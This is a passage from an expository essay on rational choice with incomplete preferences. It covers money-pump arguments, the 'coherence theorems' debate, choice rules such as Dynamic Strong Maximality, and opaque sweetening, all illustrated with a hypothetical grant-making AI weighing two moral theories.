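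Gustafsson defends separability by comparing lost options to sunk costs. Once H is out of reach, the fact that the AI used to have it does not affect whether S or H− is the better choice now. He adds that an agent that ends up with H− has reason to regret giving up H, but no reason to regret turning down S, which it does not prefer to H−.

Sunk costs usually do harm by leading people to choose something they disprefer. Here the AI has no preference between the two remaining options, so it can base its choice on its past decisions without this harm. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers a policy of this kind, on which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson accepts that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy. He replies that rationality doesn't require it, because the AI's only reason to avoid S− was that it could have S,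 and this reason disappears once S is gone. The policy also wouldn't save an agent with cyclic preferences, because that agent strictly prefers to depart from its plan.

Gustafsson's reply is reasonable if the question is what rationality requires, but it shows much less about how a capable AI would behave. An AI can follow a policy that rationality does not require, and keeping H at the last offer goes against none of its preferences. Several choice rules rely on this freedom to avoid these losses while keeping preference gaps.

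### What the "coherence theorems" assume

Many writers on AI safety have appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility or else risk following dominated plans. Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorem exists, and that the results people cite either assume completeness or concern something other than preferences.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it leaves gaps open |
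|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | An agent that satisfies four axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility | Completeness is one of the axioms, and the theorem does not mention dominated plans |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar results that also derive the agent's probabilities from its preferences | They too start from complete preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
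| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to circumstances | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links dominated policies to expected utility. But it applies only to agents without preference gaps, so it cannot show that the grant-making AI should fill its gap.

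Thornley also does not count Gustafsson's arguments as a theorem, because they depend on substantive premises such as separability. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses completeness as a premise in arguing for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that expected utility theory needs. If the pump for completeness fails, those arguments lose a premise. The argument against strict preference cycles does not depend on completeness.

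Critics reply that the theorems are real and that every theorem has assumptions. They argue that an agent with complete and transitive preferences does risk choosing dominated plans if it does not maximize expected utility, and that a plain-English summary need not list every condition. One critic gives a small theorem as an example. Suppose an agent puts a price on moving from any possible world to any other. If no round trip can drain its money, then it never pays for all three moves in a trip from one world to a second, then to a third, and back to the first. This is a substantive result about avoiding losses, but it tacitly assumes completeness by having the agent price every move.

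Some critics also defend completeness as a reasonable assumption about behaviour, because an AI that sometimes picks H and sometimes S looks indifferent to an outside observer. But the observer could use the sweetening test to tell a gap from indifference. *Why Not Subagents?* defends completeness differently, arguing that an agent's conflicting parts would benefit from contracts that fill its gaps.

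The two sides agree about most of the mathematics but disagree about whether leaving the completeness assumption unstated is a harmless simplification. It is harmless for an agent whose preferences are already complete. But an AI that treats two moral theories as incomparable has incomplete preferences, so leaving the assumption unstated takes for granted what is in dispute.

### Whether capable AI would avoid exploitation

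In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines a money-pump argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility. Its premises are that agents who violate any of the four axioms are exploitable and that advanced AI will not be exploitable.

The first step fails because no true money pump exists for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a risk of some terrible outcome, however small the risk becomes. This does not guarantee a loss, though it may look foolish. In a footnote, Bales says he suspects that the pump for completeness does succeed for the purpose of modelling how AI will behave, but he does not argue the point against Thornley.

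His main doubt is whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation. Developers will work hard to make AI competent, which should remove some exploitable behaviour. But successful organisations often remain exploitable in principle. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when each director's own preferences are sensible. This happens if, on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Firms still use boards, presumably because nobody is well placed to exploit such cycles or because voting has other benefits.

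Bales also argues that immunity to hypothetical pumps has no value. An exploiter would have to know the AI's preferences, want to exploit them and control the right goods. Such a person could often use fraud or threats instead, which also work on expected utility maximizers. Full immunity would also take effort that could make the AI better at something else, and following expected utility theory exactly is computationally intractable when the AI describes the world in fine detail.

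Bales's view conflicts with Gustafsson's Preferential Invulnerability, on which a single possible money pump is enough to make a set of preferences irrational. Both could be right, since some possibilities that matter for perfect rationality may be ones a developer can safely ignore. Bales expects AI to come closer to maximizing expected utility than it otherwise would, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

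An adversary is probably not the main danger for an agent with preference gaps, because the basic pumps are non-forcing and a trader cannot rely on them. But an AI that allocates grants for years could happen to meet offers in an unlucky order, as in the sweetening tree, and miss improvements that both moral theories favour. Bales accepts that events can produce such losses without an exploiter, and thinks this justifies a limited immunity to them.

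One drawback he describes applies to cyclic preferences but not to preference gaps. An AI with cyclic preferences that builds a successor without the cycle must remove one of its own strict preferences, so the successor may pay for things the original considers worse. An AI that fills a gap by completing its preferences keeps all of its strict preferences.

### Money pumps between moral theories

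A similar dispute concerns agents that are unsure which moral theory is true. My Favourite Theory is the view that such an agent should follow the theory it considers most probable. An AI that is 51% confident in the human-centred view would act on that view every time, so it would keep H in the souring tree.

The standard objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose one grant scores (5, 1) and another scores (4, 4). An agent following the theory chooses the first because it scores 1 point higher on the human-centred view, although it scores 3 points lower on the sentientist view.

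Gustafsson and the philosopher Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in 2014. They argued that the objection compares 3 points on one theory with 1 point on another, and that this comparison is meaningless if every exchange rate between theories is arbitrary.

They then turned to rivals that need no exchange rate. One is My Favourite Option, which tells the agent to choose whatever is most likely to be right. Suppose an agent divides its confidence equally between three theories. One ranks three grants A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three theories rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, just like the votes of the three directors. If the agent follows My Favourite Option, the three-offer pump against cyclic preferences leads it to pay for A when it could have kept A for free, which is a loss according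 to every theory it takes seriously.

My Favourite Theory avoids such pumps as long as the favoured theory does. If that theory is exploitable, Gustafsson and Torpman blame the theory rather than the rule for choosing between theories. On their argument, an agent that rejects My Favourite Theory must either accept a moral money pump or compare values across theories.

My Favourite Theory depends on how an agent counts theories. An AI with 60% confidence in sentientism, divided equally between six versions, and 40% confidence in one human-centred view would follow the human-centred view. Gustafsson and Torpman merge two versions only if the agent is certain that they will never conflict about a choice it faces, so the six may well remain separate. Gustafsson defends this result. The objection that sentientism is more likely to be right overall relies on My Favourite Option, which is vulnerable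 to money pumps. The objection that the six versions are really one theory implies that there is a better way to count theories, which My Favourite Theory can adopt.

In his later paper, however, Gustafsson presents a case that he thinks refutes My Favourite Theory. Suppose the AI gives each view a probability of 50% and knows that a new argument will soon raise one of them to 60%, but doesn't yet know which. It will then choose between two grants, one of which depends on which view became more probable.

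| The new argument favours | Specialised grant | Mixed grant |
|---|---|---|
| The human-centred view | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |
| The sentientist view | (1, 5) | (4, 4) |

My Favourite Theory recommends the specialised grant either way. If the human-centred view is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour that view and a 40% chance that it will favour sentientism. Always choosing the specialised grant therefore has an expected human-centred score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and, by symmetry, the same expected sentientist score. Always choosing the mixed grant gives 4 on both. The recommended plan has a lower expected score on both theories, and the calculation doesn't use an exchange rate between them.

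The problem also affects My Favourite Option, rules that score options by rank, and rules that give each theory's scores an equal range or variance. When there are only two grants and the theories disagree, all of these rules follow the more probable theory. The problem also arises without the odd link between the news and the available grants, as Gustafsson shows with a longer case.

The AI could avoid the loss by choosing a plan before the news arrives and sticking to it. But its later choice would then depend on a grant it can no longer make, which violates a moral form of Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson adds that a conscientious agent should not ignore new moral evidence.

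Maximizing expected moral value at a fixed exchange rate avoids the loss, but Gustafsson thinks that any such rate is arbitrary and that a universal scale of value would not remove the arbitrariness. Two versions of utilitarianism could rank every option identically while one assigned twice as much value to everything. No argument for utilitarianism supports one version over the other, so how an agent divided its belief between them would be as arbitrary as an exchange rate. He concludes that an arbitrary but constant rate might still be the best approach, unless rationality requires certainty about morality.

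Gustafsson's claim that no rule without comparisons can do better depends on a step that the grant-making AI need not accept. He finds it hard to see how a conscientious agent choosing between (5, 1) and (4, 4), with no exchange rate, could do anything but follow the slightly more probable theory. Under the unanimity ranking, however, the AI has a preference gap between these options. It may choose the specialised grant whatever the news, which is the dominated plan that My Favourite Theory requires, but it may equally choose the mixed grant both times.

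## Choice rules that avoid sure losses without filling the gaps

In all these cases, the AI's preference gaps allow it either to avoid a dominated plan or to follow one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls such situations dynamic choice problems. The AI could solve the problem by filling its gaps, or it could keep its preferences as they are and add a rule about which permissible choices to avoid when it chooses more than once.

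Elliott Thornley defends the second solution. He objects in a reply to *Why Not Subagents?* that Wentworth and Lorell consider only a "myopic veto rule", under which an agent accepts only strict improvements. Wentworth and Lorell themselves find it odd that their agents ignore the future when trading but think about it when signing contracts. An agent can do better than this rule by remembering past offers or anticipating future ones.

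### Remembering and looking ahead

Thornley's simplest rule requires the AI to remember which options it has turned down and never choose anything it ranks below one of them. In the souring tree, the AI may keep H or swap it for S. If it swaps, it has turned down H, so it must refuse H− and keep S.

The rule also avoids a sure loss in Gustafsson's four-offer tree, in which the AI holds H and can swap it for H−, H−−, S or S−, offered in that order. The AI refuses the first two because it prefers H. If it then refuses S, it must refuse S− as well. It again ends with H or S.

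Memory doesn't help in the sweetening tree, where the AI is offered H+ only if it first accepts S. It can refuse S and keep H without breaking the rule, because nobody has yet offered it anything better than H.

Under Thornley's Caprice rule, the AI lists every available sequence of trades before it makes the first trade. It excludes any sequence if it prefers the result of another, then chooses freely among the rest.

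| Sequence | Result in the souring tree | Result in the sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | H | H (excluded, because H+ is available) |
| Accept the first swap only | S | S |
| Accept both swaps | H− (excluded, because H is available) | H+ |

In the sweetening tree, Caprice requires the AI to accept S, after which it may keep S or take H+. The AI does not prefer S to H, though accepting S can make it look that way. Caprice rules out H because the AI prefers H+ to it, and allows S because the AI prefers no available result to S.

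Caprice alone does not always prevent a sure loss. Suppose the AI excludes H− at the start of the souring tree and accepts S, intending to keep it. If it then applies Caprice afresh, only two sequences remain, keeping S and taking H−. Neither beats the other, so the AI may take H−. To avoid this loss, it must remember what it excluded earlier. It therefore needs both memory and foresight, which Sami Petersen's rule combines.

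### Strong Maximality

Petersen starts from a rule for single choices. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) compares three such rules. Optimality permits an option only if the agent finds it at least as preferable as every alternative. This is too strict for an agent with gaps in its preferences, because if the AI were offered H and S, the rule would permit neither. Maximality permits any option unless the agent prefers an available alternative to it. Bradley thinks this is nearly right but mishandles some ties.

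His example is a teacher who knows only a range for each student's ability. Ann has 80–90 in maths and 60–70 in English, Bob has 56–65 and 66–75, and Carol has 75–85 and 55–65. The teacher treats two students as tied in a subject if their ranges overlap.

- Ann ranks above Bob, because she is clearly better at maths and their English ranges overlap.
- Bob and Carol rank equally, because each is clearly better at one subject.
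- Ann and Carol are unranked, because their ranges overlap in both subjects.

If the teacher must pick one student, Maximality permits Ann or Carol, since the teacher prefers nobody to Carol. But it excludes Bob, whom the teacher ranks equal to Carol, and Bradley thinks an agent should treat equally ranked options alike. Under his own rule, Strong Maximality, the agent first removes every option to which it prefers another. It then removes any option that ties with one it has removed, and repeats this second step until it can remove nothing more. The teacher therefore removes Bob, then Carol, and must pick Ann.

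The teacher's ranking breaks transitivity, which would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley regards transitivity as too demanding when preferences have gaps, because it can force an agent to compare options it has no basis for comparing. He requires only Suzumura consistency, which means that the preferences contain no cycle in which each option is at least as preferable as the next and at least one is strictly preferred to the next. Bradley proves that, for finite sets of options, Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option to choose if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. Preferences also have a completion if and only if they are Suzumura consistent.

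When preferences are transitive, Strong Maximality and ordinary Maximality permit the same options. The grant-making AI's unanimity ranking is transitive, and it would have a gap between Bob and Carol instead of a tie. So Strong Maximality rules out an option for the AI only if the AI prefers another available option to it.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that a Suzumura-consistent agent that applies Strong Maximality to each choice in turn is safe from forcing money pumps, even without foresight, provided it knows what each option yields (Proposition 1). Such a pump can force the agent's choices only through strict preferences. Suzumura consistency rules out a series of these that leads to something worse than the starting point, because the agent's preference for the starting point would complete a cycle.

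The proposition does not rule out the unforced loss in the souring tree, nor does it refute Gustafsson's argument, whose money pump relies on an agent that looks ahead and takes precautions. A myopic agent in his four-offer tree refuses H− because it prefers H. But it may later refuse S and then accept S−, incurring a loss that its preferences did not require.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

To exclude unforced losses too, Petersen applies Strong Maximality to whole plans and adds a second condition. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), a plan is permissible at a given node if and only if:

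- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans available at that node, and
- (b) no other plan that meets condition (a) was more choiceworthy at an earlier node.

Condition (a) makes the AI look ahead. At the start of the sweetening tree, it excludes keeping H because the AI prefers the plan that leads to H+. Condition (b) makes the AI take account of the options it had earlier. At the second offer in the souring tree, keeping S and taking H− both meet condition (a). But S was permissible at the start and H− was not, because the AI could have kept H, so condition (b) excludes H−.

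Petersen summarises the rule as excluding plans that another surviving plan previously "strictly dominated", but condition (b) uses the phrase "more choiceworthy". The difference matters because the AI never preferred S to H−, so a condition based only on preferences between those two plans would permit H−. S counts as more choiceworthy because it was acceptable at a point when H− was not.

Condition (b) also prevents a deadlock that the memory rule can cause. Suppose the AI can award H or S today, or wait and choose between H− and S− tomorrow, and it waits by mistake. It has now turned down both H and S, so the memory rule forbids both remaining grants. DSM permits either one, because neither was more choiceworthy than the other.

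| Rule | Possible results: souring tree | Possible results: sweetening tree | Possible results: four-offer tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Maximality at each choice, without foresight | H, S, H− | H, S, H+ | H, S, S− |
| Memory rule | H, S | H, S, H+ | H, S |
| Caprice, if the AI keeps to its sequence | H, S | S, H+ | H, S |
| DSM | H, S | S, H+ | H, S |

DSM and Caprice agree in all three trees. Unlike Caprice, DSM covers ties, intransitive preferences and chance events, and specifies what the agent may do at every later node.

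A good rule should exclude no more than it must, so that the AI's gaps can still affect its behaviour. When the agent knows the whole tree, DSM permits all and only the strongly maximal results. Petersen has since pursued this idea in *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the paper characterises the most permissive preference-based rule for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences. The question of trammelling is whether DSM nevertheless removes the gaps in practice.

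### Three ways of carrying out a plan

A rule for judging plans does not settle how an agent carries them out. Decision theorists disagree about this, so Petersen considers three approaches.

- A naive agent looks ahead at each node, picks a plan it finds acceptable, takes the next step and then reconsiders. It doesn't ask whether it will follow through.
- A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, planning around its predicted later choices.
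- A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and then carries it out.

| Proposition | Approach and rule | What the agent faces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Naive, DSM | Certainty | A plan is permissible later if and only if it was permissible earlier |
| 3 | Naive, DSM | Uncertainty, if events don't depend on later plans | The same |
| 4 | Sophisticated, Strong Maximality | No special restriction | Unforced losses remain possible |
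| 5 | Sophisticated, DSM | Certainty | The agent reaches a strongly maximal result |
| 6 | Sophisticated, DSM | Uncertainty, even if events depend on later plans | A plan is permissible later if and only if it was permissible earlier |

Strong Maximality alone guarantees only one of the two claims in Proposition 2. An option that is permissible in a large set remains permissible when other options are removed, a property Bradley calls Set Contraction. This ensures that a plan the AI accepts at the start remains acceptable as the AI moves through the tree and alternatives become unavailable.

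The other claim is that the AI never comes to accept a plan it would have rejected earlier. This would follow from Set Expansion, which says that if two options are both permissible in a small set, and one remains permissible when the set grows, so does the other. Preference gaps break this property. The AI may choose either S or H− when they are the only options, but if H is added, S remains permissible and H− does not. Bradley thinks a rule for agents with gaps should behave this way. But it also means H− can become acceptable once H is no longer available. Condition (b) prevents this, as long as the agent has followed DSM so far.

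### When chance is involved

Under uncertainty, a plan must specify what the agent will do after each possible event. Proposition 3 relies on three assumptions:

- Material Planning: each of the agent's utility functions values a plan by averaging the values of what would follow each event, weighted by the events' probabilities.
- Preference Stability: the agent's preferences between plans don't change as it moves through the tree.
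- Plan-Independent Probabilities: the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

The last assumption fails if someone acts on a prediction of the agent's behaviour. Suppose a co-funder matches the AI's grant only if it predicts that the AI won't switch the award once the money arrives. The chance of receiving the match then depends on what the AI plans to do with it. Petersen's example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards an agent according to what it expects the agent to do. Naive agents with complete preferences face the same limitation, because they only look forward. Proposition 6 removes this limitation for sophisticated agents, while keeping the other two assumptions.

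DSM excludes plans that are worse in prospect, but a plan it permits can still have a regrettable result. Suppose the souring tree's second offer, to swap S for H−, arrives only half the time. If the AI accepts S and plans to take H− whenever it can, its expected scores are (4.5, 54.5), the average of S at (0, 100) and H− at (9, 9). Neither H at (10, 10) nor S is better than this on both theories, so DSM permits the plan. The AI may then end up with H−, which is worse than H on both theories.

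This changes if the AI can toss a coin at the start to choose between H and S. The toss's expected scores, (5, 55), beat the plan's on both theories. If the AI can randomise with any odds, it can improve on every plan that risks H−, so DSM excludes them all. This example ranks gambles by their expected scores on each theory, which is open to dispute for an agent whose preferences have gaps.

The guarantees also depend on what the AI knows about the decision tree. An AI that doesn't know that accepting S will lead to an offer of H+ may refuse S and later discover its mistake. Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake if it were indifferent between H and S. Ignorance causes the loss in both cases, and filling the gap would not prevent it.

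### Why backward induction needs DSM

Backward induction normally works because an agent has a definite best choice at the last node. When the agent has no definite best choice there, Wlodek Rabinowicz's procedure solves the decision tree once for each choice the agent might make at that node, then compares the solutions.

In the souring tree, this gives the right answer at the start. If the AI would later keep S, it may accept or refuse the first swap. If it would later take H−, it should refuse and keep H. The acceptable results are therefore H and S. Rabinowicz assumes the agent then follows its plan unless it has a positive reason to deviate. Without that assumption, an AI that has accepted S and solves the rest of the tree afresh finds H− permissible again.

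According to Proposition 4, splitting does not protect every Suzumura-consistent agent that uses Strong Maximality. Petersen attributes this to the rule violating Set Expansion while backward induction compares options locally. The teacher's ranking shows how local comparisons can go wrong. Suppose she can pick Carol at once or wait and choose between Ann and Bob. Working backwards, she would pick Ann over Bob, so she drops Bob before considering Carol, whom she compares only with Ann. Carol and Ann are unranked relative to each other, so she may pick Carol. But Strong Maximality excludes Carol when the teacher considers all three students, because Carol ties with Bob and Ann beats Bob.

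In a talk on the same subject, Petersen (2024) reported that ordinary Maximality with backward induction also fails to guarantee consistent choice over time, even if preferences contain no cycles. Working backwards does not itself cause this failure. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) describes a method that first solves the later parts of a tree to discard some plans, then applies the choice rule to those that remain. In the souring tree, solving the second offer discards no plans, but comparing H, S and H− at the start then removes H−. The AI still has to rule out H− when it reaches the second offer, as condition (b) requires.

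By definition, a resolute agent never follows a plan it would have rejected at the start, so Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute choice. In the philosopher David Gauthier's version, the agent sticks to its plan even when it would prefer to do something else. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls the psychological feasibility of resolute choice a fundamental problem. The AI avoids the hardest form of this problem in the souring tree because it has no preference for H− over S to resist.

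### Three principles that cannot all be true

The drawback of all these protections is that they violate Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the options an agent can still reach should matter to its choice. The AI refuses H− at the second offer because it once had H, although H is no longer available and the AI does not prefer S to H−.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, by the philosopher Leo Yan, shows that some such conflict is unavoidable. Yan sets out three plausible principles:

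- The money-pump principle: when no risk is involved, a series of choices that the agent knows will lead to a worse result than another available series is less rational than one that will not.
- The sequence principle: one series of choices can be more rational than another only if some of its individual choices are more rational.
- The availability principle: when only the value of the options matters, one option can be more rational than another only if a comparison between the currently available options favours it.

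Two versions of the Monday and Tuesday grant decision show why the conflict arises. In the first, the AI chooses S over H+ on Monday and may keep S or switch to H on Tuesday. Switching would leave it with H when it could have had H+, so the money-pump principle favours keeping S. In the second, the AI chooses H over S+ on Monday and may keep H or switch to S on Tuesday. Switching would leave it with S when it could have had S+, so the principle favours keeping H.

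Within each version, keeping and switching follow the same Monday choice. By the sequence principle, any difference in rationality must therefore lie in Tuesday's choice. That choice is between H and S in both versions, but S is more rational in one and H in the other. By the availability principle, choosing S must then be both more and less rational than choosing H, which is impossible.

Someone might reject the sequence principle and assess a series of choices separately from its steps. Yan asks what the AI should do on Tuesday if the two assessments conflict. If there is no overall answer, the AI is left with countless separate assessments of what is rational, because every choice completes many series at once, including the series of every choice the agent has ever made. If the assessment of the single choice always takes precedence, the assessment of the series never affects what the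 AI should do. If the assessment of the series sometimes takes precedence, something besides the available options affects what is rational, which violates the availability principle.

Yan thinks rejecting the availability principle amounts to the sunk-cost fallacy. Suppose Hillary has paid to build half a canal. If she would not think an identical, naturally formed half-canal worth finishing, her past spending gives her no reason to finish this one. Likewise, nothing the AI does on Tuesday can bring back an opportunity it gave up on Monday.

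That leaves the money-pump principle, which Yan rejects. Yan holds that knowingly choosing a dominated option in a single decision is less rational than choosing an undominated one, but an agent that reaches the same result through a series of choices, as in a money pump, need not be any less rational.

Yan supports this conclusion by turning the two days into a game between two players with identical preferences. One awards H or S, and the other decides whether to keep the award or switch to a worse version of the rejected grant. Neither player has a preference between its two options, whatever the other does. Every combination of choices is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can get a result it prefers by changing only its own choice. Yet some combinations lead to S−, although both players prefer S. Yan compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players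 can each choose rationally and still reach a result that is worse for both. Yan argues that if the two players are not irrational, a single agent who makes both choices is not irrational either.

The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is limited, because each prisoner does better by defecting, whatever the other does, whereas the grant-makers give up nothing they prefer by agreeing never to switch to a worse version of the rejected grant. Their agreement also prevents the results they both want to avoid. Yan further stipulates that the agent cannot make binding commitments or acquire new preferences at will, which rules out resolute choice from the start.

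Different accounts of preference gaps suggest rejecting different principles. If one grant is better but this fact is hidden, and rational choice depends on it, then the money-pump principle is false for another reason. If S is better than H, the AI would be right to switch from H to S on Tuesday, even though it missed S+. If "better than" is vague, it is more tempting to reject the sequence principle. Each choice might then be neither clearly rational nor clearly irrational, while the pair is clearly irrational because the two choices rely on incompatible ways of making "better" precise.

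### Permission to remember

Yan considers the reply that the AI uses lost options only as a tie-breaker, when it has no preference between the options that remain. Yan accepts that deciding this way may well be rational. If finishing the canal and abandoning it were equally good, Hillary could let her past spending decide, just as she could toss a coin. But Yan denies that rationality could require her to, since she could just as reasonably ignore the money she has spent.

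Gustafsson objects to resolute choice on the grounds that the reason for keeping to a plan disappears along with the lost option. This objection is most serious for an agent that would have to act against its current preference, because that agent has a reason to abandon the plan and none to keep it. DSM never requires this. The AI uses condition (b) only to choose among plans that already meet condition (a), so it never has to pick a plan that it disprefers to another one it could still follow.

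Mandler (2025) argues in *The Rationality of Choice* that economic agents can likewise always violate completeness or transitivity without making decisions that leave them worse off.

The AI's own preferences give it a reason to adopt DSM, since at the start it prefers any plan that ends with H to one that ends with H−.

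## Preference gaps and risky choices

The AI excluded every plan that risked H− by comparing each theory's average score for the plan with its average score for a coin toss. Its preferences among grants don't require it to rank gambles this way. Because no single utility function represents those preferences, the AI needs a further principle to rank gambles, and several plausible principles conflict.

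### Opaque sweetening

The best-known conflict comes from Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010), which starts from preferences that pass the sweetening test in both directions, as the AI's preferences between H and S do. Suppose the AI must choose between two sealed proposals, L+ and R, and a fair coin has already decided which grant each one funds. L is an unsweetened version of L+, included for comparison.

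| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| L+ | H+ (11, 11) | S+ (0, 110) | (5.5, 60.5) |
| L | H (10, 10) | S (0, 100) | (5, 55) |
| R | S (0, 100) | H (10, 10) | (5, 55) |

L+ has the higher expected score on both theories. It offers the same chances as R of a health grant or an animal grant, and each grant is better than its counterpart in R. Hare also argues that any argument the AI could give for R over L+ works equally well for L+ over R, which leaves the sweetening as an unopposed reason to take L+.

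But if the coin landed heads, the AI is choosing between H+ and S, and if it landed tails, between S+ and H. It has a preference gap in both cases, so it knows that it would not prefer L+ if it could see the coin. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield objects to requiring the AI to prefer L+, because the AI cares about getting better results and is certain that L+ won't produce a result it prefers.

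### The Never Worse Principle and transitivity

Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, states the idea behind Schoenfield's objection as the Never Worse Principle. If there is no state in which an agent prefers one gamble's result to the other's, rationality doesn't require it to prefer that gamble. Doody shows that this principle is inconsistent with three others:

- Neutrality: an agent should be indifferent between gambles that offer the same results with the same probabilities.
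- Strict Dominance: an agent should prefer a gamble if it prefers that gamble's result in every state.
- Sensitivity to Sweetening: an agent that prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z should prefer X to Z.

The AI should prefer L+ to L by Strict Dominance and be indifferent between L and R by Neutrality. It should therefore prefer L+ to R, although the Never Worse Principle permits it to lack this preference.

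A supporter of the Never Worse Principle can reject Neutrality. On this view, it matters which result occurs in which state, because that determines what the AI can know about how the gambles' actual results compare. The AI knows that it doesn't rank the actual results of L and R against each other, so it should have a preference gap between the gambles too.

Doody (2019) argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that if a plausible decision theory for agents with preference gaps obeys the Never Worse Principle, it must violate transitivity. The argument doesn't need Neutrality. It uses a principle that applies only when the agent can rank the two gambles' results in every state: if each gamble has the same average advantage over the other, the agent should be indifferent between them.

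Suppose one switch determines whether the health grant goes ahead on heads or on tails, and another does the same for the animal grant.

| Switch settings | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Health on tails, animals on heads (R) | S | H |
| Both on heads | H and S | Nothing |
| Health on heads, animals on tails (L) | H | S |

Moving the health grant from tails to heads adds H in one state and removes it in the other. The AI can rank the results in both states, and the gain equals the loss if the value of each grant doesn't depend on the other, so the AI should be indifferent between the first two rows. For the same reason, it should be indifferent between the last two rows, which differ only in moving the animal grant from heads to tails. By transitivity, it should be indifferent between R and L, and so should prefer L+ to R.

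If the AI accepts every step except the last, its preferences resemble those of Bradley's teacher. It ranks L+ above L and L equal to R, but does not rank L+ against R. These preferences contain no cycle, but under Strong Maximality the AI could choose R over L+ only when L was unavailable. Doody accepts that agents with preference gaps already face money pumps, but argues that the money pump against intransitive preferences is more serious.

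The Never Worse Principle has another drawback, which Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, considers a powerful argument against it. Suppose one gamble gives (0, 40) on heads and (8, 40) on tails. Only the human-centred score varies, so a risk-neutral AI should value this gamble like a sure (4, 40). A second gamble gives (4, 20) on heads and (4, 80) on tails, so the AI should value it like a sure (4, 50). The AI should prefer the second gamble, even though it has a preference gap between the two gambles' results on heads, and again on tails. The Never Worse Principle therefore interferes with the ordinary treatment of gambles even when neither gamble contains a gap between its own results.

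Those who prefer L+ also have something to explain. In another of Doody's cases, a coin toss has put a ski holiday in one box and a beach holiday in the other, and one box also contains $20. You have a preference gap between the holidays. You can pay $2.50 for the box with the money, or you can roll a die. If you roll a 1, you get the other box; otherwise you get the box with the money for free. Five times out of six, rolling gives you a result you prefer to the result of paying, and it never gives you one you disprefer. But paying leaves you with $17.50 for certain, while rolling gives you $16.67 on average. If you value money in proportion to its amount and rank gambles by expected value, you must pay. Doody thinks that anyone who accepts this owes an explanation of why rolling is impermissible.

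### The case for stochastic dominance

Ralf Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that agents should rank gambles by stochastic dominance even when they cannot compare all the results. On the usual definition, one gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every possible result, the first is at least as likely as the second to yield something at least as preferable, and for some result the first is more likely to do so.

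Lederman, following an observation by Russell, notes that this definition needs revising when preferences have gaps. Suppose one gamble has a 70% chance of funding both H and S and a 30% chance of funding nothing. Another has equal chances of funding both, H alone or S alone. The first gamble meets the definition because it has a 70% chance of a result at least as good as H, compared with 67% for the second, and likewise for S. But it may fund nothing, which is worse than any possible result of the second gamble.

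The corrected definition divides both gambles into portions of equal probability and pairs each portion of one with a portion of the other. One gamble dominates if its result is at least as preferable in every pair and preferred in at least one. L+ still dominates R, because H+ pairs with H and S+ with S.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defends the preference for L+ against the argument that the AI may adopt now the attitude it would have if it saw the coin. Suppose one gamble gives H+ on heads and H on tails, and another gives H on heads and H+ on tails. The AI knows it would not be indifferent once it saw the coin, but it should be indifferent now. An agent therefore can't always adopt an attitude just because it knows it would have that attitude with full information.

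They also consider the idea that only preferences between final results should matter. One way to apply it is to ignore any state in which the AI has a gap and prefer the gamble that does better in the remaining states. This produces a cycle when three states are equally likely:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | H+ | S | H |
| G2 | H | H+ | S |
| G3 | S | H | H+ |

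G1 beats G2 in state 1, G2 beats G3 in state 2, and G3 beats G1 in state 3. All other comparisons are preference gaps, so the AI would prefer G1 to G2, G2 to G3, and G3 to G1.

Francis and Gustafsson instead look at the considerations behind each preference. On the human-centred measure, L+ scores 11 points higher than R on heads and 10 lower on tails. On the sentientist measure, L+ scores 89 points lower on heads and 100 higher on tails. Each kind of consideration favours L+ overall, although neither settles the comparison between the grants in either state.

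Their direct argument uses transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle rather than numerical scores. Under the Sure-Thing Principle, an agent can ignore any state where two gambles have the same result. They also assume that if one result is at least as good as another in every respect the agent cares about, the agent doesn't mind which result goes with which side of a fair coin. This assumption covers the pair H and no grant, and the pair S and no grant.

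| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | H | S | Nothing |
| B | Nothing | S | H |
| C | S | Nothing | H |
| D | S | H | Nothing |

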